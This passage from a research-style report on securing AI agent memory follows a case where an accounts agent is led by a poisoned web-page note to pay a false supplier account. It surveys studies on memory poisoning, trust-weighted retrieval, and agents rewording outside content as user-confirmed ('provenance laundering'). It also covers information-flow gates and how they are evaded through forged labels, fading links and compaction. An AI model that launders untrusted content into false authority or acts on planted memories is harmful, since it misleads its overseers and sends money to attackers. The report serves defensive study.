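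The system prompt would explain that only the separate field counts. In half the runs, the new account would belong to the supplier, so an agent could not do well by refusing every change. Half the runs would also include the note with the old account, because models handle a conflict between two sources differently from a single doubtful source.

The researchers would record which account the agent says is correct, whether it opens the source or asks an employee, and whether it sends the money. They would test whether the agent recognizes unreliable sources in a separate session, so that the question doesn't prompt it to consider reliability before paying. An agent might correctly describe a web page as unreliable and still send the money.

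The experiment would be affordable. Detecting a drop from 50% to 40% in how often the agent pays the new account takes nearly 400 runs per condition by the usual statistical standards. Four labels, two possible owners of the account, and the presence or absence of the old note make 16 conditions, or about 6,200 runs per model. Zhang and colleagues made 24,000 requests to each model they tested, although a run with several actions costs more than a single question.

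The most informative comparison would be between the false and verified labels, because the agent sees the words "supplier portal" in both. If the agent pays the new account equally often under both, the authentication has not affected the model's decision, and only software outside the model can use it. If the agent pays much less often under the false label, attackers should then be allowed to rewrite the page, because a better forgery may still work.

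## Ranking memories by source and counting independent sources

When the accounts agent searches its memory on 24 March, the search ranks the notes before the model reads any of them. The software could use origin labels then, for example to rank a note from the supplier portal above one from a public web page. In court, this would be a question of how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The fifth premise is that knowing where content came from reduces harm even when nobody knows whether it is true.

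### False memories that screening missed

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested this on Aegis, an open-source memory system from Karunanidhi's own company. The test used 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories. Each question came with a history of about 250 exchanges, which Aegis stored as separate memories. A search returned the 15 highest-ranked memories, and a language model either answered from those or responded that they did not contain the answer.

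For each question, Karunanidhi had another model write three short exchanges that gave a wrong answer in ordinary words. For example, one user had 20 Spotify playlists, but the planted exchanges said 15. The exchanges reused the question's wording but contained no instruction or trigger, and nobody tuned them against the search. These 360 false memories made up 1.2% of the collection and cut the share of correct answers from 85.0% to 30.0%. For every question, all three false memories reached the model, and one of them ranked first.

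Aegis screens each memory before storing it. It checks the format, looks for passwords and personal data, applies rules for known forms of injection, and uses a language model to judge doubtful text. This screening caught 83.2% of the indirect injections in a standard test set but none of the 360 false memories. It also flagged 3.5% of harmless texts that contain suspicious words. The paper's abstract reports a false alarm rate of 1.5% alongside the 83.2%, but that is the rate for screening without the language model.

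A better filter of the same kind would probably not help. A sentence that mentions 15 playlists looks as ordinary as one that mentions 20, and only someone who knows the user's account can tell which is false. The wording of the supplier note also doesn't show whose account the number belongs to.

### How much similarity a trust score can outweigh

If screening can't detect a false memory, the search could still rank it low because of its origin. Leaving out three other terms, such as one for age, Aegis scores each memory like this:

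score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust

Here w_s and w_t are the weights for similarity and trust. The trust value depends only on the channel. It is 0 for untrusted channels such as web pages, 0.7 for the user's own conversations, and up to 1 for the system's own settings. In the experiment, the planted memories had a trust value of 0 and the genuine ones 0.7.

A genuine memory ranks above a planted one if

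w_s × similarity(genuine) + 0.7 × w_t > w_s × similarity(planted)

Rearranging this gives the largest advantage in similarity that the trust score can outweigh:

similarity(planted) − similarity(genuine) < 0.7 × w_t / w_s

Aegis shipped with weights of 0.60 for similarity and 0.15 for trust, so trust could offset a similarity lead of up to 0.7 × 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.175. The planted memories reused the question's words, which made them 0.32 closer to it than the genuine evidence, and the trust score was too weak to offset this lead. Karunanidhi, who had chosen the trust weight by intuition, then raised it.

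| Setting | w_s | w_t | Margin | Correct answers (%) | False memory ranked first (%) | Places taken by false memories (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust score | – | 0 | 0 | 30.0 | 100 | 20.0 |
| As shipped | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.175 | 31.7 | 87 | 20.0 |
| Raised | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.544 | 47.5 | 2 | 8.8 |

The shipped weight added two correct answers out of 120, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The raised weight produced a real improvement, but accuracy was still far below the original 85.0%.

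Suppose the note with the supplier's new account has a similarity of 0.96 to the payment query, and a differently worded note from the portal has 0.70. With the shipped weights, the new account scores 0.576 and the portal's account 0.525, so the new account ranks first. With the raised weights, the scores are 0.432 and 0.560, so the portal's account ranks first.

### When the true answer comes from an untrusted channel

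The raised weight lowers the score of every untrusted memory by 0.245 relative to the user's own conversations, while similarity can add at most 0.45. An untrusted memory would need a similarity above 1.04 to outrank a trusted one with a similarity of 0.5, and the maximum is 1. A history of 250 exchanges almost always contains a trusted memory at least that similar to the question. In practice, the raised weight made the trust score filter out untrusted content, whether or not it was false.

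Karunanidhi built two more collections to test this. In one, about 19% of the memories were harmless exchanges labelled untrusted, so about 94% of the untrusted memories were harmless and the rest were planted. The raised weight still increased correct answers from 31.7% to 70.0%. This collection favours the method, because none of the harmless untrusted memories contained an answer, so removing them only cleared away distractions.

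The other collection contained no attack, but the memories with the true answers were labeled untrusted. Without a trust score, the model answered 85.8% of questions correctly. With the raised weight, the model received none of the memories containing the answers, and its accuracy fell to 4.17%, or 5 of 120 questions.

The filter also excluded honest content more strictly than it excluded the attack. In the original collection, false memories still took 8.8% of the places at the raised weight because they closely resembled the questions. Honest answers that were less similar to the questions took none.

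The value of the raised weight therefore depends on how much useful content arrives through untrusted channels. It raised accuracy by 17.5 percentage points on questions under attack in the original collection, but lowered it by 81.7 points on questions whose evidence was untrusted. If it has no effect on other questions, it improves overall accuracy only when attacked questions outnumber those that rely on untrusted evidence by nearly five to one. An agent that constantly reads the web and is rarely attacked would be less accurate with it.

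Safety matters as well as accuracy. When the true evidence was untrusted, 96.2% of the answers were that the memory did not contain the information. For a payment, "I don't know" is much safer than a confident wrong account number. So within the same company, the fifth premise can hold for payments but not for ordinary questions.

### Limiting the number of places

Karunanidhi concludes that no weight in this formula can resist an attacker without also excluding honest untrusted content. The experiment tested only two weights, on one memory system with one embedding model, so the conclusion rests more on the arithmetic than on measurements. But the attack was weak, and an attacker who tuned the wording could gain more than 0.32 in similarity.

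The paper proposes limiting how many of the 15 places untrusted memories may take, instead of lowering their scores. Neither trusted nor untrusted memories could then fill the whole list. Karunanidhi has not built or tested this.

The limit would have to be below three to change anything, because false memories took exactly 3 of the 15 places in the undefended test. A limit of one would still leave one false memory in view, and it might keep out an honest untrusted memory that was less similar to the question, because similarity would still decide which untrusted memories got in.

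For the supplier, such a limit would at least show the model both accounts, which helps because models handle an unreliable source better when a reliable one contradicts it.

### A memory system that stopped every attack

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026) report a much better result in *Forget to Improve*. Their system, CURATOR, manages the memories of agents that run on small devices with limited storage, such as robots. It scores each memory by its expected value, minus its expected harm, divided by its size. The expected harm includes a provenance term. With four poisoned memories, attacks succeeded 75% of the time without this term and never with it. With the term, the rate stayed at zero for up to fifteen poisoned memories.

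CURATOR's provenance term combines where a memory came from, how often it has reinforced itself across sessions, and how closely it resembles an injected instruction. The attacks contained instructions, so the third signal could detect them. A legitimate memory from another agent has the same outside origin as an attack, but CURATOR accepts it because it doesn't read like an instruction. The researchers tested the term by removing all three signals together, so the result doesn't show how much origin alone contributed.

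CURATOR also uses its scores earlier than Aegis, at a gate that decides whether a memory from another agent enters the store. Aegis had already stored the false memories and could only rank them lower. A plain false statement such as the supplier note would probably get through the gate, because CURATOR would have little to distinguish it from an honest memory from outside.

Its protection also depends on correct labels. When attackers forged a memory's origin to make it look like the agent's own experience, their success rate rose to 30% with fifteen poisoned memories. In a test on physical devices that shared memories over a wireless link, 2–3% of attacks succeeded even without a forged origin.

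A third system, *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026), bases trust in a memory on the behaviour of the agent that wrote it. Each agent has a trust score that rises with consistent behaviour and falls when the agent contradicts established facts. In simulations, honest agents ended at about 0.95 and an agent that wrote false content at 0.05. An agent that behaved well for 100 operations before turning hostile ended at 0.25, below the 0.3 threshold at which the system blocks further writes. Bhardwaj measured these scores but not whether the agents' answers improved. The method would not help with the supplier note, because an honest agent with a good record wrote it.

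### Three notes, one source

Another way to weigh a claim is to count the sources that support it. By 24 March the accounts agent might have four notes about the supplier's account.

| Note | Account | What the custody record shows |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Old | The agent copied the number from the supplier portal |
| 3 March | New | The agent wrote the note from the web page |
| 10 March | New | A background process merged the 3 March note with an employee's message about payment terms |
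| 17 March | New | The agent wrote the note after using the 10 March note to answer a question |

Three notes give the new account, but the account in all three comes from one web page. The Cochrane Handbook, a guide to reviewing clinical evidence, addresses a similar problem by counting studies rather than the articles about them. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that reviewers link all the reports of one trial and keep the useful details from each.

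The difference can decide where the money goes. Suppose that account numbers on public web pages are right 80% of the time, that a number from the portal is still current 95% of the time, and that one of the two accounts must be right. Suppose also that both accounts seem equally likely at first. Treating every note as an independent source gives these odds in favour of the new account:

(0.80 / 0.20)³ × (0.05 / 0.95) = 64 / 19, or about 3.4 to 1

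Counting the web page once gives

(0.80 / 0.20) × (0.05 / 0.95) = 4 / 19, or nearly 5 to 1 in favour of the old account

Nothing about the supplier differs between the two calculations. The first favours the new account only because the agent rewrote the same claim twice.

### How models treat repeated reports

Without help, many models mistake copies of a report for independent confirmation. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave models false claims about invented people, along with news reports supporting the claims. Llama 3.2, a small open-weight model, accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three identical copies under different outlets' names. For phi4, another small model, the figures were 21% and 90%.

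Telling a model that the copies share a source does not always fix this. A note that all the reports reprinted one wire story made no clear difference to the two small models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model from 2025, accepted 64% of the false claims after a single report without a note, but with three copies and the note it rejected every claim, including true ones. It seems to have taken the note as a warning, when it should have treated the three copies as one report.

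The way software divides a text into records can have a similar effect. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) presented four passages from one document as either one record or four, with the same words in the same order. Across four small open-weight models, splitting the document raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10.3 to 32.7 percentage points. Joining passages from four different sources into one record lowered the probability of the answer they supported by 9.1 to 31.8 points.

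Some of this came from the headings and identifiers that each extra record adds. When both versions had the same number of slots and the same length, the effects shrank to between 0.6 and 13.3 points, and 4 of the 16 could have been due to chance. Still, a memory system that saves a long web page as several memories may give that page more influence than a short page.

Liu and colleagues also tried labelling the records by source and telling the models to count each source once. In most cases this did little, and at best it reduced the effect of copying by 10.6 points. The researchers therefore recommend grouping records by source before the model reads them. Each group keeps any details that differ between its records but appears to the model as a single item.

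*How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross, Koopman and colleagues, 2026) found that duplicates and paraphrases of a document did not significantly improve a model's answers, so its results don't justify the influence of extra copies. Adding documents from different genres, such as news and blogs, improved answers by 17–47%.

Texts in different genres can still come from the same source, though. Liu and colleagues wrote four texts in different genres from one brief about an invented product. Presenting them as four records instead of one made three of the four models tested more likely to favour the product, by 9.7 to 27.4 points, and the fourth less likely. An attacker could have a language model write such variations in seconds.

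### What a second report is worth

Counting each source once is correct for exact copies, but it can discard real evidence in other cases. Two employees who phone the same supplier on different days share a source, yet the second call could reveal a mistake in the first. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali calculated how much such reports should count in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026). Each report in their test answers a yes-or-no question and is right 65% of the time. Dependence is the correlation between two reports from one source, meaning how strongly they tend to be right or wrong together.

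The table shows how much evidence three agreeing reports from one source provide. The last column gives the resulting probability of a claim that starts at 50%.

| Dependence | Worth in independent reports | Probability that the claim is true (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no shared errors) | 3.000 | 86 |
| 0.3 | 1.702 | 74 |
| 0.6 | 1.274 | 69 |
| 1 (copies) | 1.000 | 65 |

Recent models can do this calculation if they have the numbers. When the prompt stated how the reports depended on each other, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the correct probability in all but 3 of 5,952 answers. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave three copies of one report almost as much weight as three separate reports.

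An instruction to use only each source's earliest report improved Haiku's answers when the reports were copies. It made Opus and Sol less accurate whenever the reports contained some independent evidence, because they followed the instruction and ignored that evidence. Shao and colleagues also described the dependence between reports in words instead of numbers and left out the other details of how the reports arose. With that description, the two stronger models matched the correct probability in only 319 and 435 of 998 cases.

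A company will rarely have a number for the dependence between two sources. It doesn't need to estimate one for the three supplier notes, because the custody record shows that the later notes added no new information about the account. Their dependence is 1, so the software can count all three as one source.

### Counting with a custody record

To count sources, the software follows each note's pointers back to the original material, then groups the notes that lead to the same original. It has to do this separately for each claim. The 10 March note has two sources, the web page and an employee's message, but the employee wrote only about payment terms. If the software counted sources for the whole note, it would wrongly treat the employee as a second source for the account number.

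If a pointer is missing, the software can only infer the source from the wording. Metales and colleagues tested a standard tool for finding near-duplicates. It matched 92% of lightly edited copies to their originals, but none of the copies that language models had reworded, and agents usually reword text when they write notes. Comparing names, numbers and quotations caught 81–91% of the reworded copies, depending on the model, but only 17% of articles in which journalists had used the same source and added their own details.

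Liu and colleagues prove that when two different histories could have produced the same text, no tool that reads only the text can always tell which one did. For example, two notes with identical wording might come from one page or from two separate phone calls. A custody record distinguishes these cases if the software made it when the content arrived. A safe rule is that a note with no recorded source adds nothing to the count of independent sources.

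The record can't show what happened before the content reached the company. If two websites copied the same press release, the agent would record two addresses. In a sample of 200,000 news articles, Metales and colleagues found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the copies they examined came from news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. The number of originals in a complete custody record is therefore only an upper limit on the number of independent sources.

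Requiring two sources before believing a claim can still let false claims through if copies are counted as independent sources. Metales and colleagues simulated this rule with false claims that each appeared in an original report and ten copies. The duplicate detector missed 8% of copies, and a single missed copy counted as a second source. The chance of missing at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%, and the rule accepted 57% of the false claims. It also rejected half the true claims, because they had only one source.

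A better method was to show a language model one report from each group of copies and have it judge each claim. Compared with showing the model every report, this cut the share of false claims it accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model. The share of true claims it accepted fell by at most 4.2 points. The method did not help when separate sources had agreed to tell the same lie.

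Most of what the accounts agent remembers also has just one source, so the company could reasonably require a second source only for changes of bank details. An employee might then email the supplier and get a reply from its usual address confirming the new account. The custody record would correctly show two originals, a web page and an email, but it would look the same if one thief had broken into both the supplier's website and its email.

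## Limiting what untrusted memories can cause

The accounts agent could see the portal's note ranked first and still prepare a transfer to the new account. But the transfer has to pass through ordinary software, where a gate can refuse it regardless of the model's output. The gate applies the same rule every time, whereas the fourth premise, that origin records change what the agent does, holds only unevenly for models. The gate still has to determine which memories a payment depends on and how much authority each one has.

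### Labels that follow data through a session

Information-flow control, a computer security method from the 1970s, labels every piece of data and carries the labels along when a program combines data. With two integrity levels, trusted and untrusted, anything derived from both is untrusted. Two systems from 2025 applied the method to AI agents.

The first, CaMeL, writes the agent's plan as a program in a restricted form of Python and checks each tool call against the origin of the data involved (*Operationalizing CaMeL*, 2025). The second is FIDES, which Microsoft researchers describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025). It labels data by integrity and by confidentiality, meaning who may read the data. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks both labels against a policy. A typical policy allows a payment only if everything that led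 the model to propose it was trusted.

Under that policy, an agent that reads one outside email cannot make any more payments in that session. FIDES reduces the problem by storing untrusted results in variables and showing the planning model only the variables' names. If the next step depends on an email's contents, a second model with no tools reads the email. The software can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no, so a hostile email can pass only one bit of information.

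Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent running on GPT-4o. With the checks on, none succeeded against any of the three designs tested. However, the checks greatly reduced task completion in some areas. The basic agent completed 98.8% of banking tasks without checks and 37.5% with them, and FIDES with checks completed 52.5%. Many of the banking tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent.

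### Why this does not cover memory

On 3 March, FIDES would have labelled the supplier's page untrusted and refused any payment based on it. But the agent only saved a note that day, and the label lasts beyond the session only if the memory store keeps it. Ding and colleagues point out that developers usually reason about an agent's safety one task at a time, which fails once a saved record can authorize a later action.

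The gap is more in the software than in the theory. The formal model behind FIDES labels data that a tool writes to storage, but *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) notes that FIDES does not carry its labels through when a language model writes a memory. AgentDojo could not have exposed this because none of its tasks carries memory between sessions.

### A firewall for memory

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, extend the idea to stored notes. Their Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall sits between the agent and both its memory and its tools. Each memory has six fields:

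- the content
- the source
- a trust level
- the history of transformations
- risk labels
- whether the memory derives from outside content

The model writes only a note's content. The surrounding platform sets the fields that give it authority, so the words "confirmed by the user" in a note have no effect. The trust levels, from lowest to highest, are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system.

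The central rule is that rewriting never adds authority:

authority(claim) ≤ lowest authority among the sources that support it

The rule applies to each claim separately, so the account number in the merged note of 10 March has only the authority of an external page. The only exception is an approval the platform has recorded for the same user, target, kind of risk and scope.

The gate then compares this authority with the risk of the action.

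| Action | Lowest authority that can support it |
|---|---|
| Searching or reading a page | External |
| Opening a saved workflow or account page | User history |
| Sending, posting or deleting something | User-confirmed |
| Purchase or payment | User-confirmed |
| Changing a password or other credential | User-confirmed |

To find the memories behind a payment, the gate first uses any memory identifiers the agent cites. Otherwise it matches details such as the account number, and if the match is unclear, it considers every retrieved memory and applies the lowest trust level. Relying on the agent's citations looks like a weak point, because a misled model could cite a confirmed memory while copying the account number from another. In a small test with unrelated confirmed memories, the firewall blocked all ten hostile cases, but it isn't clear whether any involved a false citation.

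The new account has only external authority, so the gate would reject the transfer. It would also reject the old account unless an employee had confirmed it, because a trusted tool such as the portal ranks below user confirmation.

### Readable warnings were not enough

Xu and colleagues measured how often models made outside content seem more authoritative when rewriting it. They counted a memory as laundered if it presented that content as the user's history, an established workflow or a confirmation. On cases adapted from AgentDojo, the laundering rate ranged from 0.958 to 1.000 across six models. The models had only 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the prompt did not ask them to track sources, so the rates are weak evidence of how a current model would do with a careful prompt.

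In the same cases, only 5.2–49.0% of attacks led to an unauthorised action. Even when few attacks succeed, the memory store can therefore contain many notes with the wrong authority, which could lead to unauthorised actions later under a different request or with a more compliant model.

The team also removed parts of the firewall to see which ones mattered. In one version, the memory writer put readable provenance cues in the text, but there was no gate. On synthetic cases, attacks succeeded 96.7% of the time with these memories when Qwen2.5-3B wrote them, compared with 86.7% for ordinary summaries. With Llama 3 8B, the rate was 100% for both. On the AgentDojo cases with Qwen2.5-3B, the rate was 8.3% for ordinary summaries and 21.9% with the cues. In a fourth test, the cues seemed to work, but the researchers attribute this to how they converted the data.

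The version with a gate but no reliable provenance stopped every attack, but in most of the tests it also stopped every legitimate action. With both a gate and reliable provenance, no attack succeeded and every confirmed action went ahead.

### Authority that rewriting cannot raise

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, asks which kinds of defence can resist laundering at all. The paper considers three ways to launder a memory:

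- The agent summarises untrusted content in its own words, as it did with the supplier's page.
- A trusted tool returns content that an attacker supplied, for instance when a company search tool returns a saved copy of the page.
- An attacker plants several untrusted items that agree with each other.

Let D(x) be the authority that a defence gives to memory x, on a scale from untrusted through agent to trusted. The defence is malleable if some memory x and some sequence of laundering steps t satisfy

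D(t(x)) > D(x)

A filter that judges claims by their wording is malleable, because rewording a claim to sound more innocent can give it more authority. A defence is non-malleable if no sequence of these steps raises the authority of any memory.

Louck describes the write, retrieve and act steps in TLA+, a language for specifying systems, and has a program check every state that the model can reach. The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement of two confirming sources. It gives three results:

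- **T1:** a gate that decides from content, or from a derivation link that rewriting can break, can be laundered into allowing a forbidden action. The program's example has three steps: write untrusted content, paraphrase it, act.
- **T2:** if the system does not fix each memory's origin when it is written, a forbidden action becomes possible.
- **T3:** a gate that uses the fixed origin, with a strict rule for exceptions, allows no forbidden action in any of the 3,270 reachable states.

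T2 shows only that this design fails without origin binding; a different design might work without it. T3 is nearly true by definition because, as Louck acknowledges, the model's condition for allowing an action is the security requirement itself. The check is still useful for finding loopholes between the steps. Louck also argues that the result holds for any number of memories and sessions, with part of the argument checked by machine and part by hand.

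The system built on this result has four mechanisms:

1. The software fixes each memory's origin from the channel it arrived on. Untrusted content can cause no consequential action, the agent's own notes can inform, and content from the user or a trusted tool can support an action.
2. Anything derived from untrusted content stays untrusted, including the output of a trusted tool that received untrusted input.
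3. An untrusted value can gain authority only if two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user authorises the specific action.
4. A hash chain records every decision. It helps an investigator but blocks nothing.

Independent here means separate cryptographic identities, separate administrators and no shared source of data. Two services from the same vendor would count once.

### The supplier payment at the gate

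When the agent proposes a payment, Louck's algorithm works through the following checks. The table applies them to both accounts.

| Check | New account | Old account |
|---|---|---|
| Which retrieved untrusted memories support this value? | The notes of 3, 10 and 17 March | None |
| If there are none, allow | Continue | Allow |
| How many independent trusted sources confirm the value? | None, since the portal lists the old account | – |
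| If at least two do, allow | Continue | – |
| Has the user just authorised this exact action? | No | – |
| Otherwise, deny | Deny | – |

The three March notes all inherit the web page's origin, so their agreement adds no evidence. An employee could then call the supplier on a known number and approve the payment. The approval works once and covers only that tool, account and amount. It becomes void if the account number changes afterwards.

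If the supplier really had changed banks and updated the portal, the new account would have one trusted confirmation. It would still need either a second confirmation, perhaps from a bank's payee-checking service, or an employee's approval.

The first check leaves a gap if a thief uses a stolen password to put a false account number in the portal. No untrusted memory supports the number, so the algorithm allows the payment with the portal as the only source. The payment would face more scrutiny if the agent had also read the number on a public page. The two-source rule applies only to values that untrusted memories support, though Louck presents it as a limit on the damage from one compromised channel. A company could close the gap by requiring a second source for every changed account number.

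### From 68% to zero

Louck compared this system with four alternatives on eight models from six companies, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the table, a confirmed legitimate action is supported by two trusted sources, and an unconfirmed one is supported only by untrusted content.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded (%) | Laundering attacks that succeeded (%) | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed (%) | Unconfirmed legitimate actions allowed without asking (%) |
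|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Scoring the content | 0 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Tracking derivation | 0 | 47 | 100 | 0 |
| Information-flow control within a session | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Origin-bound authority | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The four alternatives are Louck's own simplified versions of each kind of defence. The stand-in for CaMeL and FIDES treats all stored memory as clean, so its result had to match the result with no defence. Its 68% shows the effect of protection that stops when the session ends and does not predict how FIDES would perform with a labelled memory store. For the derivation stand-in, Louck likewise assumes that summarising breaks the link to the source.

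Other tests address some of these doubts. Louck reproduced four published memory attacks, which succeeded 38.2% of the time without a defence and never with origin binding. On Mem0, origin binding reduced the attack success rate from 50.0% to zero, and the agent completed 95 of 96 legitimate actions with or without the defence. The origin labels survived because the monitor recorded them outside the text that Mem0 rewrote.

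Louck also tried to improve the content filter by having a language model score each memory for malice and testing different score thresholds for blocking. The filter stopped every laundering attack only at a threshold that also stopped every legitimate action. At the strictest threshold tested that allowed all legitimate actions, 25.9% of attacks got through.

### When the link to a source fades

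MemLineage, Ouyang and Hou's system, signs each memory, records it in a Merkle log and links it to the memories that were in the context window when the model wrote it. Unlike the other two systems, it can weight each link from 0 to 1 by how strongly the older memory influenced the new one. The new memory inherits an untrusted label through a link only if that link's weight exceeds a threshold.

This avoids marking a note untrusted because of a page that had nothing to do with it. The danger is that the label can fade out over several rewrites. Suppose the first link has weight 0.9 and each later weight is 70% of the one before. The fifth is then

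0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22

With a threshold of 0.3, the software stops applying the label at that point. It finds no strong link to an untrusted source, so it treats the note as trusted by default, even if the account number is unchanged after all five rewrites.

Ouyang and Hou report this failure themselves and say it can be caused deliberately, either by leaving out the link to the source or by surrounding the source with trusted material to lower its weight. A stricter setting refuses sensitive actions based on memories with no recorded source, but it also refused a legitimate reminder that the user had saved directly. The simplest setting gives every link full weight, so the label never fades while the links exist, but one untrusted page in the window then marks every note written from that window.

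The system's gate can recover some of this lost usefulness by checking each part of an action separately. For a payment, the policy lists which sources may set the recipient and which may set the amount. In 13 constructed cases that mixed trusted and untrusted content, a gate that checked the context as a whole blocked every action. Checking each part separately still blocked all 13 of the attacker's values but allowed nine of the actions to be completed.

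It did this partly by repairing actions, replacing the attacker's value with one from a trusted source. In a test of six pairings of a banking task with an attack, using an agent set up to trust tool output, every attack succeeded without a defence and none did with MemLineage. With repair, the agent completed four of the six tasks. The trusted values came from the benchmark's correct answers, which stood in for data from an authenticated bank or invoice system.

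In the supplier example, repair would replace the new account with the old one from the portal. That is right if the page was false, but if the supplier had changed banks and not yet updated the portal, the payment could go to a closed account. Asking an employee would be safer.

### Proving what the user asked for

All these gates give the user's words more authority than a web page's, so they work only if the software correctly identifies which words are the user's. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) show in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* that deployed software easily loses track of this. They recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Each time, the software inserted the summary as a user message.

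Compacting a session into a summary can defeat gates such as Progent, which reads the user's latest message and writes a list of permitted actions before any tool runs. After compaction, Progent reads the summary instead of the user's request. In one experiment, the user gave the landlord's account number, and the agent then read a notice with a different number. After the session was compacted, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Permissions written from the summary allowed payment to the notice's account in 91% of cases with one model and 59% with another, while permissions written from the user's own words never allowed it.

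The earlier compaction experiments used a forged approval, but here the notice contained only an account number. Recent models usually flagged planted instructions in their summaries and rarely flagged planted data. Fei and colleagues prove a limit that explains the difference. For any gate that sees only text, with no separate record of who wrote it,

P(allows a genuine record) − P(allows a forged record) ≤ d

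where d measures how well anyone could tell the two kinds of text apart, from 0 for identical to 1 for always distinguishable. A planted instruction looks unlike an ordinary invoice, so d is large. A false account number in the usual format can make d zero, and then no better model or prompt can help.

In their solution, the agent still reads the summary, but the gate receives the user's messages exactly as the user wrote them. The software attaches a keyed code and a number to each message on arrival. After compaction, the gate checks that it has every message, complete and in order, and grants no permissions if anything is missing. It checks the order because an attacker could replay an old but genuine request to pay someone, and completeness because an attacker could leave out a cancellation.

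Without this gate, seven attacks succeeded after compaction in 40 attacked AgentDojo sessions, and the agent completed nine of the 40 tasks. With the gate, no attacks succeeded while the agent read the summary, and the agent completed 13 tasks. It completed 19 when the software also presented the summary as a tool result. OpenAI made a simpler change to Codex on 15 October 2026, so that its reviewer no longer attributes summaries to the user. Replayed messages still got through the researchers' own version of such a filter when they came from a file the agent could edit.

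This would not determine which account receives the supplier's payment. The employee asked the agent to pay the latest invoice without naming an account, so even with a perfect copy of the request, the agent would have to get the account from its sources. A company would need separate checks for what its employees said and what came from the agent's memory.

### Where the protection stops

Each of these results depends on the software labeling content correctly on entry. When Xu and colleagues forged 10% of the confirmation records, attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time. Wrongly marking 10% of actions as low-risk raised the attack success rate from zero to 11.2%. Missing labels were less dangerous because the firewall blocks actions in uncertain cases. With 20% of provenance records missing, no attack succeeded, but only 81.4% of legitimate actions went ahead.

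Compromised sources are harder to handle. In Louck's tests, an attacker who controlled one of the two confirming sources never succeeded, but one who controlled two independent sources succeeded 67% of the time. Requiring three sources brought the success rate back to zero.

The gate also has to trace a value to the memory it came from. This is simple when an account number appears whole in a payment request, but harder if the model assembles the number from fragments in several notes, a case Louck leaves unsolved.

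These gates check actions, not conversation, so the agent can still give biased answers. An employee might ask which account the supplier uses, and the agent might reply with the new one. If the employee types that number into the next request, the system loses track of its origin and treats it as the user's own words, which can support a payment. Fei and colleagues also treat anything users paste into their messages as the users' own. Showing the origin beside every account number in an answer would help only if people read it.

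### Would full utility hold in ordinary use?

Louck's 100% figure covers legitimate actions that two independent trusted sources confirm. When only one source confirms an action, the system never acts without asking. Xu and colleagues' legitimate high-risk cases already included the user's confirmation. Both studies therefore show that their gates allow properly supported actions, but neither measures how often everyday actions have that support.

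An accounts department might manage these confirmations well. If it makes 1,000 payments a month and 50 involve a new or changed account, confirming those changes at ten minutes each would take employees a little over eight hours. Many companies already phone suppliers about such changes.

An agent that books hotels or orders parts from unfamiliar shops takes most of its details from the web. Few of those details have two independent trusted sources, so the agent would ask the user to approve almost every purchase. People who receive constant requests tend to approve them without looking, and Costa and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit this.

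The attack rates of zero do not include that risk, because these tests count an attack as blocked when the gate pauses the action and requests approval. If employees approve 40% of requests without checking, about 40% of the fraudulent payments that reach them will go through. Xu and colleagues did not measure this fatigue, and Louck did not test whether users would approve a fraudulent request.

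A company can reduce the number of approval requests by keeping a list of verified supplier accounts that the agent can read but not change. Payments to listed accounts would go through without approval, and employees would approve only additions and changes to the list. The approval screen should show where the new account number came from and prompt the employee to call the supplier on a telephone number already on file, since a page that supplied a false account number could also supply a false telephone number.

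## Reconstructing what an agent knew after an incident

Suppose the accounts department had no gate, and the agent sent the money to the new account on 24 March. The supplier complains on 14 April. An investigator has to find out what information the agent had when it prepared the transfer and why it chose that account.

The investigator needs records from the time, because asking the agent would not help much. The model would write its explanation from whatever is in its context window in April, and it has no access to the window of 24 March unless the software saved it.

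### What the company must have kept

| Record | What it should contain | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Exact prompt | Everything the model received before it proposed the transfer, with typed roles, the system prompt and any memories the software inserted | Whether the model had the new account number, and how the text presented it |
| Retrieved memories | The query, and the identifier, hash, rank and score of each result | Whether the old account came back too |
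| Memory store | All memories and embeddings as they stood on 24 March, with the search settings | What the search left out |
| Model and software | Exact versions of the language model, the embedding model and the agent program, with their settings | Whether a later test uses the same system |
| Tool results | Full requests and replies, with times and hashes | What the web page, the portal and the bank returned |
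| Approvals | Who approved the payment, when, and what the screen displayed | Whether an employee approved this account or only the invoice |

A log of search results can't replace a copy of the memory store. Suppose the search returned five memories and the portal's note ranked sixth. The log would contain no trace of the old account, but an investigator with a copy of the store could rerun the search and find the note just below the cut-off.

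Copying the memory store takes little space. With 10,000 memories, each with about 1 kilobyte of text and an embedding of 1,536 numbers, a full copy is about 70 megabytes, and a year of daily copies is about 26 gigabytes.

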